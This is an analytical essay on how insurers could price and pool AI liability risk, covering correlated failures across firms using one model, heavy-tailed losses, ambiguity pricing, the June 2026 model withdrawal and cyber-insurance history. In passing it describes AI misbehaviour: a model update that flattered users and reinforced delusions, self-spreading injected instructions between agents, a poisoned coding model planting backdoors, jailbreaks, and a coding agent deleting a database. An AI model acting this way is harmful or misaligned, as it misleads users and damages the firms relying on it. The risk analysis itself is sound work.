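Here σ is the standard deviation of the loss on a single policy, *n* is the number of policies, and ρ is the correlation between the losses on any two of them. ρ is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if all the policyholders have their losses in the same years.

For one of these policies, σ is about $995,000. If losses are independent, the formula reduces to σ/√*n*, which is about $31,000 per policy, or $31 million for all 1,000. At a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is about $316 million, ten times as large, though the insurer still expects to pay $100 million.

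In this example, even a correlation of 0.1 means that when one firm has a loss, the chance that any other given firm has one in the same year is about 11% instead of 1%.

Selling more policies solves the problem only if the losses are independent.

| Policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation, independent losses | Standard deviation at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 million | $31 million | $316 million |
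| 10,000 | $1 billion | $99 million | $3.1 billion |
| 100,000 | $10 billion | $315 million | $31.5 billion |

As the insurer grows, the standard deviation falls from 31% of expected claims to about 3% if losses are independent, but stays at about 315% if they are correlated. In the formula, increasing *n* shrinks (1 − ρ)/*n* towards zero but doesn't change the second ρ, so the standard deviation of the average can't fall below σ√ρ.

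### A failure that 300 firms share

Assuming the same correlation for every pair of firms is a simplification, because losses are more correlated between firms that use the same AI model. It is more realistic to add one shared failure to the independent losses. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 policyholders use the same model, and each year it has a 0.5% chance of a failure that costs each of them $10 million.

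The failure would cost the insurer $3 billion, but it has only a 0.5% chance of happening each year, so its expected cost is $15 million a year. That chance matches the regulators' once-in-200-years standard. The insurer still needs $3 billion of capital to be sure it can pay. If investors want an extra 8% a year on top of what the capital earns in reserve, holding it costs $240 million a year, 16 times the expected loss.

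If the insurer charged only the 300 users of the model for this, each would pay $850,000 a year to insure an expected loss of $50,000. Many would refuse. Spreading the cost over all 1,000 policyholders would reduce it to $255,000 each, but the 700 firms that don't use the model could get a better price from an insurer that covered only firms like them.

A large insurer could do better than this, because the same capital can back policies for unrelated disasters. A hurricane and a model failure are unlikely to happen in the same year, so property insurance customers could bear some of the $240 million. Reinsurance spreads the cost in a similar way.

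*The Market for Catastrophe Risk* finds that premiums for insurance against natural disasters are high relative to expected losses, especially after a catastrophe. It also finds that most insurers have historically bought little reinsurance against the largest events, although that protection should be the most valuable.

An insurer might also not notice the risk of the shared failure until it happens. There is about a 90% chance that 20 years would pass without it, and the claims would look independent throughout. An insurer that relied on its own records would hold far too little capital.

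*Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) models insurers that may run short of cash when they have to pay many customers at once. Customers who know that their claims will arrive together may doubt that a very cheap policy will pay out, so at low prices demand can rise with the price. The paper shows that such a market can fail, and that the failure can be a stable equilibrium, which does not correct itself.

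### Heavy tails

Pooling can also fail when losses are independent, if their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that a single loss can be so large that it outweighs all the others. In the examples above, by contrast, no single loss exceeds $10 million.

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If *m* is the smallest possible loss, the chance that a loss *X* exceeds an amount *x* is

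P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α, for any *x* of at least *m*.

The number α sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Suppose a firm has one loss a year of at least $1 million. The chance that the loss exceeds $100 million is 0.01% if α is 2 and 1% if α is 1.

The expected loss is $2 million when α is 2 and infinite when α is 1 or less. No real firm can lose an infinite amount, but an infinite expected loss in the model means past averages are useless for predicting future losses, because a new loss will eventually far exceed all the earlier ones.

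*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves that pooling makes such risks worse. If α is 1 or less, the average of several independent losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any amount above the minimum. The table shows this for two firms that pool their losses and split them equally. Its last two rows give the capital that would cover losses in 199 years out of 200.

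| | α = 2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one firm's loss exceeds $10 million | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that the average of two firms' losses exceeds $10 million | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| Capital needed for one firm | $14 million | $200 million |
| Capital needed for two firms together | $22 million | $406 million |

Each firm in the pool bears half of its own loss and half of the other firm's, so it takes smaller losses more often. At α = 2, the smaller size outweighs the higher frequency, and the two firms together need less than twice the capital of one firm on its own. At α = 1, half of an enormous loss is often still ruinous, and the two firms together need slightly more than twice the capital.

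Between these values, pooling reduces uncertainty, but slowly. At α = 1.5 the losses have no finite standard deviation, so the earlier formula does not apply. Averaging 1,000 of them reduces the uncertainty to about 1/10 of that on one policy, compared with about 1/32 for independent losses with a finite standard deviation.

Policy limits cap the insurer's payments on extreme losses. When α is 1 and the limit is $50 million, the insurer's expected payment is about $4.9 million instead of infinite. Chen and colleagues show that pooling cannot be worse at every level of capital when the expected loss is finite. But *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends a version of the infinite-mean result to losses with an upper bound, so a limit does not necessarily make pooling work well.

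*Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, by Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, models how a whole market can fail to pool catastrophic risks. Even when insurers together have enough capital to share a risk fully through reinsurance, each may choose neither to offer the insurance nor to join the reinsurance market. This can happen when losses have heavy tails and the insurers have limited liability, so their owners can lose only what the company has. Sharing a few heavy-tailed risks may leave an insurer worse off, while sharing a great many would help, so no insurer wants to join first. A central agency might get them all to join at once.

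It is unclear whether AI losses have tails this heavy. Researchers have used infinite-mean models for nuclear accidents and fraud, among other things. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* reports that none of the specialist AI insurance products it studied has a published claims history detailed enough to estimate α.

### What deployers have in common

There is better evidence that AI losses could be correlated. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for more than 80% of deployments. If the three had equal shares, each would supply about 270 of an insurer's 1,000 policyholders, close to the 300 in the example.

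Several reinsurance brokers have warned about correlated losses from AI. Gallagher Re expects flaws in widely used models to cause losses across industries and countries at the same time, as Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. The European Systemic Risk Board, a public body that doesn't sell insurance, has also called a small number of AI providers a single point of failure, according to Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*.

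A common provider is only one of the things that could connect deployers' losses. The table draws its other examples from Trout and colleagues.

| Shared cause | How it could lead to many losses | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| A model update | Every deployer that uses the model receives the same fault | In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the update within about a week because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce delusions |
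| A shared tool | One flaw exposes all of the tool's customers | Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce |
| Self-copying malicious instructions | One hijacked agent passes them to the next | Researchers have only demonstrated such attacks |
| Interacting agents | One agent's mistake becomes another agent's evidence | In an experiment, two agents each recognised a scam, then grew overconfident by agreeing with each other instead of checking |
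| A court ruling | Conduct common to many firms suddenly becomes costly | Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s |

A new model can also raise the risk for firms that don't use it. Anthropic's Mythos models can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If criminals gained access to such a model, they could attack an insurer's policyholders no matter which AI provider the policyholders used.

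A court ruling can also cause losses across model providers at once. Suppose an appeals court decides that a lender may not charge a late fee unless a person has reviewed it. Every lender whose agent charged fees without review could then owe refunds for past years, whether its agent ran on a model from Anthropic or from Google. An insurer could not have avoided these simultaneous claims by spreading its policies across different models.

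Losses from interacting AI agents are the hardest to estimate. Agents at two banks might each sell because the other had sold, as automated trading programs have done in past market crashes. No such failure among AI agents has yet caused a catastrophic loss, and Trout and colleagues expect that no more than 50 people worldwide study these failures full-time.

Insurers have long covered some correlated losses, such as those from hurricanes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* argues that a model failure is harder to insure because it has no obvious scale of severity. An insurer can estimate a storm's damage from its wind speed and the buildings in its path, but has no equivalent measurement for an update that makes a model slightly worse at reading contracts.

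### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Deployers lost access to shared models in 2026 because of a government order rather than a fault. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the letter cited national-security authorities and ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

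An insurer would have had little chance of predicting this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, apparently triggered it. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

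There is little evidence of what the interruption cost deployers. MarketScale, a trade publication, reports that firms in finance, healthcare and software lost without warning tools they used in daily operations, but it gives no figures. Enterprise DNA mentions that customers had until 20 June to claim refunds for Fable 5 credits. A refund covers the price of the service, which may be much less than the business a firm loses without it.

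The losses were probably small. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* notes that Fable 5 had been on public sale only since 9 June, so not many firms could have come to depend on it. The order also did not cover Anthropic's older models, and many customers could presumably return to those.

Withdrawing a model that firms had used for a year could cost far more. If 300 policyholders each lost $50,000 a day for 19 days, their combined loss would be $285 million, nearly three times the claims the insurer in the example expects in a normal year. If they all switched to another model after one day, they would lose only $15 million. To estimate the loss well, the insurer therefore needs to know both how many firms use a model and how quickly they can replace it.

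It is also unclear how much of such a loss an insurer would pay. A deployer would claim under contingent business interruption cover, which applies when a supplier's failure stops the deployer's own work. The insurer might argue that a provider obeying a government order has not failed. Some AI insurance policies also exclude large-scale outages at model providers.

### Is the risk still small?

AI appears to be causing less harm per use. AIUC compared public records of AI incidents with measures of how much people used the most advanced AI between 2023 and 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are noisy and that the index combines very different kinds of incident.

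The figures are reassuring for an insurer whose premiums rise with its customers' AI use, as Trout and colleagues recommend. If premiums stay fixed, the insurer faces four times as many incidents after two years. An insurer also can't tell from a falling incident rate how correlated its losses are. In the example with 300 firms, its ordinary losses could fall by 80% without changing the probability of the $3 billion failure.

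Deployers can protect themselves against some shared failures. Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup from a different provider ready, and that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses. Developers also replace much of their software every few months, so claims from a hidden flaw have less time to build up than asbestos claims, which accumulated for decades.

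Backups work well against outages because an outage is obvious, but they do little about wrong answers that nobody notices. If an update makes the lender's agent miscalculate fees, the agent still appears to work, and the lender has no reason to switch until borrowers complain. By then the lender owes refunds on every wrong fee. Backups may also fail in a large outage if thousands of firms turn to the same alternative provider at once.

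### Are the worst losses growing?

Trout and colleagues argue that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. They contrast Air Canada's refund dispute, which began in 2022, with the Wolf River suit of 2025 and with a growing number of wrongful-death suits, some of which they think could settle for tens of millions of dollars. They also count about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025, 140% more than the year before.

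These examples are weak evidence of what a typical deployer faces. Wolf River's damages are still only a claim, and its suit is against a model provider, as is a prominent death case against OpenAI that CSIS describes. The number of lawsuits also doesn't show how much plaintiffs win.

As incidents become more frequent, the largest loss would tend to grow even if individual incidents became no more dangerous. With Pareto losses, the largest of *n* losses grows roughly in proportion to *n*^(1/α). If incidents quadruple in two years, as the AIUC index suggests, the largest loss would typically double when α is 2 and quadruple when α is 1. A record loss in 2026 would therefore not prove that the tail had become heavier.

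Firms are nevertheless giving AI systems more power to do damage, which is a good reason to expect more severe incidents. Air Canada's chatbot could only misinform customers, while PocketOS's coding agent could delete a company's database. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, and reliability is improving more slowly than capability. If a firm lets an agent move money because it makes fewer mistakes than last year's model, the firm may have fewer losses but a larger worst-case loss.

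To tell whether severity is rising, an insurer would have to compare losses from similar tasks over time, such as the cost per database deletion in 2025 and 2027. It would also need to record how much authority each agent had. Otherwise it could not tell whether agents were causing larger losses at the same work or doing riskier work.

### What exclusions can contain

Insurers currently limit correlated AI losses by excluding some of them and keeping policy limits low. Trout and colleagues call these methods "blunt (but effective)". Low limits alone would not be very effective, because an insurer that covered 300 users of one model for up to $25 million each could still owe $7.5 billion after one failure. To avoid this, it would have to exclude failures of the provider or cap its total payout for any one event.

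Such an exclusion is also hard to apply. If the lender's agent charges thousands of wrong fees, the insurer would have to show that the fault lay in the provider's model and not in the lender's instructions. That may be impossible unless the lender kept detailed logs of what the agent did.

Insurers could instead limit how many users of each model they cover, much as political-risk insurers limit their exposure to each country. If the insurer in the example accepted only 100 users of any one provider's models, a shared failure would cost at most $1 billion, and holding capital against it would cost $80 million a year. But the insurer could then cover only 300 users of the three largest providers' models. To sell 1,000 policies, it would have to find 700 more customers who use other providers' models, which account for fewer than one in five deployments.

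*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* considers provider concentration the hardest AI risk to insure. It says a serious provider failure that caused widespread losses without much disrupting the insurance market would count against this view. The June withdrawal was not a good test, because there is no sign that it caused widespread losses.

Exclusions would also affect the result of such a test. If insurers had excluded the failure, the insurance market could be unaffected while deployers bore the losses themselves. A deployer might then try to recover its losses from the provider, but thousands of the provider's other customers would be doing the same.

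## Pricing a risk that has no loss history

An insurer that does not exclude AI losses must price them. For older risks, it starts with its own records of frequency (the share of policies that have a claim each year) and severity (the average cost of a claim). In 2026 the reinsurer Gen Re gave the example of an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies. About 2% of the policyholders have a contained incident each year, such as a ransomware infection on one network, and the average claim is $250,000. The insurer expects 200 claims a year costing $50 million in total, or $5,000 per policy. It charges an average of $15,000 per policy, which includes a loading of $10,000 above expected claims.

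Few records of past losses exist for AI. Trout and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rarely if ever give exact costs. They propose a formula that multiplies severity by the probability of failure per use and by the amount of use. The insurer then adjusts the result for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of shared failures, and divides by one minus its profit margin. If the adjusted figure is $90,000 and the insurer wants a 10% margin, the premium is $100,000. The calculation is easy, but the insurer still has to find a figure for each input.

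### Known and unknown odds

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Gen Re illustrates the difference with two urns, an example borrowed from Daniel Ellsberg. A clear urn holds one amber marble and 19 blue ones, so a ticket that pays $100 if an amber marble is drawn is worth $5. A frosted urn also holds 20 marbles, but nobody can see how many are amber, so the same ticket could be worth anything from nothing to $100.

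Gen Re then supposes that 4,000 of the 10,000 cyber policyholders use the same AI coding assistant, and that someone has poisoned the assistant's underlying model so that it recommends code containing a hidden backdoor. No insurer has a record of such an event, so the insurer cannot estimate its probability or calculate an expected loss. It does know its maximum loss, because each policy has a $2 million limit. It could owe at most $8 billion, about 53 times its yearly premiums.

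Gen Re proposes limiting the loss in the contract. A sub-limit of $100,000 per policy for failures of shared software would reduce the maximum loss to $400 million. That is about 267% of a year's premiums, and many cyber reinsurance contracts stop paying at around 300%. The insurer can work this out from only the number of users, the sub-limit and its premium income.

Even with the ceiling, the insurer needs a probability to price the $400 million it might owe. If the chance of owing it in a given year is 1 in 100, the expected cost is $1,000 for each of the 4,000 firms. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is $100. The sub-limit lets the insurer survive a wrong guess, but a deployer that loses $2 million would have to bear $1.9 million of it.

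Some statisticians reject Knight's distinction because people reveal a probability whenever they accept a bet. An insurer that sells this cover for $500 per firm, before expenses, acts as if the chance were no more than 1 in 200. But another insurer with the same information could reasonably charge ten times as much.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose 4,000 firms each hold a $2 million AI policy for a year and none makes a claim. The insurer cannot conclude that losses never happen. If losses are independent and each firm has a yearly chance *p* of one, the probability of a clean record is

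(1 − *p*)^4,000.

The probability of seeing no losses is 5% when the loss frequency *p* is about 0.075%. Any higher frequency would have produced at least one loss more than 95% of the time, so 0.075% is the 95% upper bound on *p*. If every loss used the full limit, the expected loss would be at most about $1,500 per policy.

The same record is almost no evidence about a cause that would hit every policy at once. For such a cause, the insurer has observed one year without a strike, not 4,000 independent policies without a loss. The upper bound on its yearly probability is 95%, because an event with a 95% yearly chance would still fail to happen in one year out of 20.

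| Clean record of 4,000 policies | Upper bound on yearly frequency, independent losses | Upper bound on yearly frequency, one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.075% ($1,500 per policy) | 95% ($1.9 million per policy) |
| 10 years | 0.0075% ($150) | 26% ($520,000) |
| 20 years | 0.0037% ($75) | 14% ($280,000) |

An insurer would need about 600 years without a loss to bring the bound for a shared cause down to 0.5%. The true chance may be far below these bounds, and no firm would pay $1.9 million for a $2 million policy. But an insurer that wants to charge much less has to justify the price with something other than its claims record.

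### Charging extra for ambiguity

Insurers tend to charge more when they are unsure how likely a loss is, a kind of uncertainty economists call ambiguity. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports surveys of actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers. Each compared the premiums they would charge when all experts agreed on the probability of a loss with those they would charge when the best estimate was the same but experts disagreed widely.

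The actuaries' task came from Hogarth and Kunreuther's *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992). A computer manufacturer wanted to know what to charge for a warranty on a part that cost $100 to repair, with 100,000 units insured. In some versions the parts would fail independently, and in others they would all fail together. Of 1,165 actuaries, 463 gave valid answers, but only 14 to 22 priced each version in the table. The table gives the median premium as a multiple of the expected loss.

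| Chance of failure | Independent, known odds | Independent, ambiguous odds | All together, known odds | All together, ambiguous odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Ambiguous odds raised premiums most when failures were rare and would happen together, as they would if a widely used AI model failed. Six actuaries, all of whom had been given ambiguous odds, refused to insure the risk at all.

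Underwriters priced liability for an underground chemical tank with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, so the expected loss was $10,000. Their average premium was about $17,500 when both the probability and the size of the loss were known, $27,000 when the probability was ambiguous, and $32,300 when the size was uncertain too.

Only 9% of the reinsurers answered, so Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed some. Reinsurers said they would probably still offer cover if experts disagreed about the odds, perhaps at a higher price, but they tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact. An AI deployer may therefore get a high quote if two testing companies disagree about its agent, but no quote if the insurer suspects the deployer has hidden a failed test.

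In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 US insurance professionals to price cover for 1,000 homes, each facing $100,000 of damage from fire, flood or a hurricane. Two risk-modelling firms either agreed that the yearly chance was 1%, agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. Mean one-year premiums were 25% higher for the range than for the agreed 1%, and 30% higher for the disagreement. The difference between the range and the disagreement was not statistically significant.

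Averaging could explain some of the increase. The midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer that did not mind ambiguity might have charged 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues checked for this and still found an extra charge, but their manuscript gives the expected loss at the midpoint as $1,125 when it should be $1,250. If they used the lower figure, the check made an extra charge too easy to find. However, median premiums rose by between 50% and 92.5%, which is more than averaging alone can explain.

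Charging for ambiguity can be sensible. Dietz and Walker (2017) model an insurer that must keep its chance of ruin low and considers the whole range of estimates of that chance. It generally needs at least as much capital for a more ambiguous set of policies as for a less ambiguous one. Suppose estimates of the annual chance of the $3 billion shared failure in the earlier example range from 0.2% to 0.6%. If the insurer knew the chance was 0.4%, the failure would be too rare to count under a once-in-200-years (0.5%) standard. If it has to allow for 0.6%, it needs the full $3 billion in capital, which costs $240 million a year.

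For a rare loss, this caution may raise an insurer's price above what a customer will pay, even if both have the same information. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1989) reports experiments in which participants, including professional actuaries, set prices both as insurance companies and as consumers, and disliked ambiguity more when they acted as companies. None of these studies tested what happens when a rival can undercut the price, so loadings in a competitive market may be smaller.

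### Why careful firms leave

Charging extra for ambiguity makes adverse selection worse. The lender's policy with a $15 million retention costs about $1.28 million a year if the insurer assumes a 1% chance of the $100 million award. For a lender with $150 million of future profits, the policy is worth buying if the true chance of the award is above about 0.82%. If the insurer adds 25% for ambiguity, the premium rises to $1.59 million and the threshold rises to 1.03%, so a lender with the average risk of 1% does better without the policy.

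Lenders that have tested their agents and know their risk is low leave first. If the remaining lenders have an average 1.5% chance of a loss, the insurer needs about $1.91 million from each to earn its usual loading. The insurer has to raise the price again, which drives away more of the safer lenders.

A careful lender could stay if it could prove that its risk was low. Firms may differ enough to make such proof worthwhile. Trout and colleagues describe researchers who tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The models were of similar age and ability, but the results varied greatly, apparently because their safeguards differed.

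### Substitutes for a loss history

Insurers can estimate the severity of some AI losses from past losses that didn't involve AI. Trout and colleagues argue that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted material creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. The comparison works for a single error, but a chatbot can repeat the error far more often than an employee can.

To estimate how often failures occur, they recommend performance evaluations, which run the customer's own system through realistic tasks and count its failures. Suppose the lender's agent decides 10,000 sample late-fee cases and gets 20 wrong. If it makes a million such decisions a year, the insurer can expect about 2,000 wrong fees. At $30 each, refunds would cost $60,000.

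The test is much less useful for pricing the $100 million award, which also depends on how long the errors go unnoticed, whether borrowers sue together and what a court decides. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about small losses. With no errors in 10,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 0.03%, or about 300 wrong fees a year.

Red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, gives the insurer some idea of the worst loss. If testers cannot make the lender's agent disclose borrowers' records, the insurer has reason to expect fewer large data leaks. But a more skilled attacker might succeed, and Trout and colleagues warn that an AI system's refusals often weaken over a long conversation. When several agents work together, testers can also corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others stop the error or pass it on.

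Insurers could measure exposure by collecting data on how much a firm uses AI, just as some car insurers record how far and how well their customers drive. Revenue is a poor measure, because one lender may use AI only to summarise meetings while another of the same size lets it manage every loan. Trout accepts that insurers may have to rely on rough measures such as size and industry. These can keep total premiums in line with total claims, but they don't give a firm a lower premium for making its agent safer.

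Insurers can also ask experts to describe possible disasters and estimate their cost, but this helps only with disasters that someone has thought of. Trout writes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers had long modelled epidemics and coped fairly well, while insurers that covered businesses' lost income suffered heavy losses, partly because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. The government order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 was similarly hard to foresee.

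### The index of incidents per use

AIUC's index may look like the start of a loss history. Between 2023 and 2025, its incident measure rose 3.8-fold, or about 100% a year, and its usage measure rose 19-fold, or about 350% a year. The incident measure averages four series: reports in a public incident database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. The usage measure combines the number of users, the number of messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending, which counts double.

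Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio after leaving out one or two of the series at a time. It fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception used only the AI companies' disclosures, which contain little data for 2023. When they left out just one series, whichever it was, the 2025 ratio was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level.

They list several reasons for caution. The index has only three yearly data points, and its incidents include misuse that companies blocked and lawsuits that courts have not decided. Most of the usage data cover consumers, but deployers are businesses, which have reason to keep their failures quiet. A comparison within one company also shows much less improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about an eighth. OpenAI may also have become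 better at detecting misuse, which would raise the count.

AIUC has a commercial interest in the result because evidence that the technology is becoming safer could attract customers and investors. But it published its method and the index's weaknesses, so others can check the calculation.

The index gives neither the cost of an incident nor an absolute rate, so an insurer could not use it to set a premium. It does suggest that a price per use would soon be out of date. An insurer that kept its 2023 price per use would have collected about five times as much premium per incident in 2025 as in 2023.

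### Did nuclear insurers get the odds right?

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers can price a catastrophic risk with very little data. Their example is nuclear power, where they say pricing was "remarkably accurate" by the 1970s. *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981) is part of the evidence. It estimated accident probabilities partly from insurers' premium income. According to Trout, the premiums implied one serious accident in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). An official study had estimated one in 20,000, and a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

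Wood, in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, shows how to infer odds from a premium, using a 1973 calculation by Herbert Denenberg, a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner. For damage between $40 million and $95 million, insurers charged $1,000 a year per million dollars of cover. About 42% of that went on expenses, leaving $580 for claims. That is enough to cover average claims if the chance of paying out the full $1 million is about 1 in 1,700 each year.

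The 1979 Three Mile Island accident happened after about 500 reactor-years of US experience and led to $25 million in damage claims. Wood calculates that insurers' premiums implied odds of about 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year for an accident of that size, while the official study implied 1 in 33,000. Compared with the actual record of one in about 500 reactor-years, the insurers were too optimistic by a factor of about two and the official study by a factor of 66.

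But one accident is weak evidence that the insurers' estimate was accurate. At the 95% confidence level, one event in 500 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000 reactor-years. Wood reasonably concludes that the accident made the official estimate implausible, but one accident could not show that the insurers' estimate was right to within a factor of two.

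The premiums may not even have reflected what insurers believed about the odds. Wood reports that the manager of the nuclear insurance pools said no company would commit its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. Denenberg inferred odds of 1 in 1,700 from that same price, so the insurers may have thought an accident much less likely than that. After an accident, an insurer that charged extra because it was uncertain can look as if it had known the odds.

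Insurers also limited what they could lose. In 1973 they offered no more than $95 million of cover, while the official study considered accidents that could cause $14 billion in property damage. Their prices are therefore weak evidence of how likely they thought the worst accidents were.

There is better evidence that nuclear insurers could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. They inspected each site and added surcharges for poor results. Trout reports that the insurers' ratings correlated with the regulator's reports and with an industry safety index that is usually private. AI insurers might likewise learn to rank deployers by testing their systems, even if they cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

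### Why new data age quickly

A deployer may replace its AI model within months, whereas a nuclear plant changes little between inspections. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing a system, putting it to use and learning from the results takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with ten years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants.

Claims take longer than that to settle. Suppose the lender's agent charges wrong fees in 2026, borrowers sue in 2027 and the case settles in 2028. The insurer then learns the cost of mistakes made by a two-year-old model. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will have grown 64-fold by then. The old claims could make the new risk look too high, because newer agents make fewer mistakes, or too low, because firms trust them with more important work.

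Ignoring old data leaves the insurer with less evidence. If half of its 4,000 claim-free policy-years involved a model that customers no longer use, only 2,000 may be relevant to its replacement. The upper bound on the expected loss then doubles to about $3,000 per policy. If all the customers have just switched models, the insurer has no relevant claims record.

Trout and colleagues suggest repeating technical tests often, for instance every quarter. A one-year policy may still cover models that do not exist when the insurer sets the price. The insurer could require a new test before the lender changes models, or sell cover for three months at a time. Either would keep the price closer to the current risk, but a lender that learned from a bad result that it needed cover could then lose it.

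## What cyber insurance shows

When insurers began selling cyber policies in the late 1990s, they had the same difficulties they now have with AI. They had almost no claims records, their customers relied on the same few suppliers, and nobody was sure which older policies covered the new losses. The market still grew, though most cyber losses remain uninsured. According to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), businesses worldwide paid about $16 billion for cyber insurance in 2025, up from less than $1.5 billion in 2013.

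### From guesswork to ransomware

Insurers first tried to keep cyber losses out of their ordinary policies. CSIS dates the early, narrow exclusions to the late 1990s and the growth of a separate cyber market to the 2010s. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) describes how insurers also fought in court to avoid paying for data breaches under traditional policies, which left gaps for cyber policies to fill.

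Insurers did not agree at first on what a cyber policy should cover. An executive at Chubb expected claims over what companies published online, while Ty Sagalow at AIG wanted to cover the income a business lost when attackers flooded its website with traffic. To set a price, Sagalow's team treated such an attack like a fire and asked technology executives how often attacks would happen and how long they would last. Sagalow later called the result "a complete guess". The policies were still profitable, as claims reportedly cost AIG only 11% of its first $100 million in sales.

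By 2007 more than half of US states required companies to tell people when their data had been stolen. Customers could then sue, so companies wanted insurance against those suits. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues studied how insurers priced it. Insurers had told state regulators that they relied on public reports of breaches, competitors' prices, prices for other kinds of insurance, their underwriters' experience, or guesses. Schneier (2017), in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, quotes the study's finding that many insurers charged a flat rate.

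One insurer reported no claims in three years. Woods and Wolff think such records made insurers more optimistic. As more insurers entered the market, competition weakened their checks on customers. AIG had once given a 25% discount to companies that passed an outside security audit, but by the 2010s, companies were choosing the insurers with the shortest questionnaires.

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and demand money to unlock them, then surged. Among the largest US cyber insurers, the typical cost of claims rose from about a quarter of premiums in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2021. AIG's claims that year cost 131% of its premiums. Woods and Wolff report that most insurers failed to predict the surge and reacted by raising prices sharply.

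According to Pain and Romanosky, cyber insurance premium income grew by 27% a year from 2014 to 2022, but by only 7% a year after adjusting for changes in price. The price of the same cover must therefore have nearly quadrupled. From 2022 to 2025, premium income grew by 7% a year, but by 15% a year after the same adjustment, which implies that prices fell by about a fifth.

A company that bought cyber insurance in 2014 therefore could not be sure of affording it in 2022. A deployer that finds AI cover cheap today faces the same uncertainty, because the price may reflect how few claims there have been rather than a low risk.

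### NotPetya and the war exclusion

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread through updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by companies doing business in Ukraine. The US drugmaker Merck received the updates through a server in its Ukrainian office. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines around the world within 90 seconds, and eventually more than 40,000. It reportedly caused more than $10 billion of damage worldwide, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*.

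Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion from its property insurers, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). Its 26 policies had combined limits of $1.75 billion, above a $150 million retention. The policies explicitly treated the corruption of computer data as physical damage, but they excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers refused to pay because their consultant had concluded that the attackers were very likely working for Russia.

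The New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division rejected this argument in *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). The court held that the exclusion required military action, so it did not apply to an attack on an accounting-software company and its civilian customers, whoever was responsible. The trial judge had noted that insurers knew governments were carrying out cyberattacks but had kept nearly the same wording for years.

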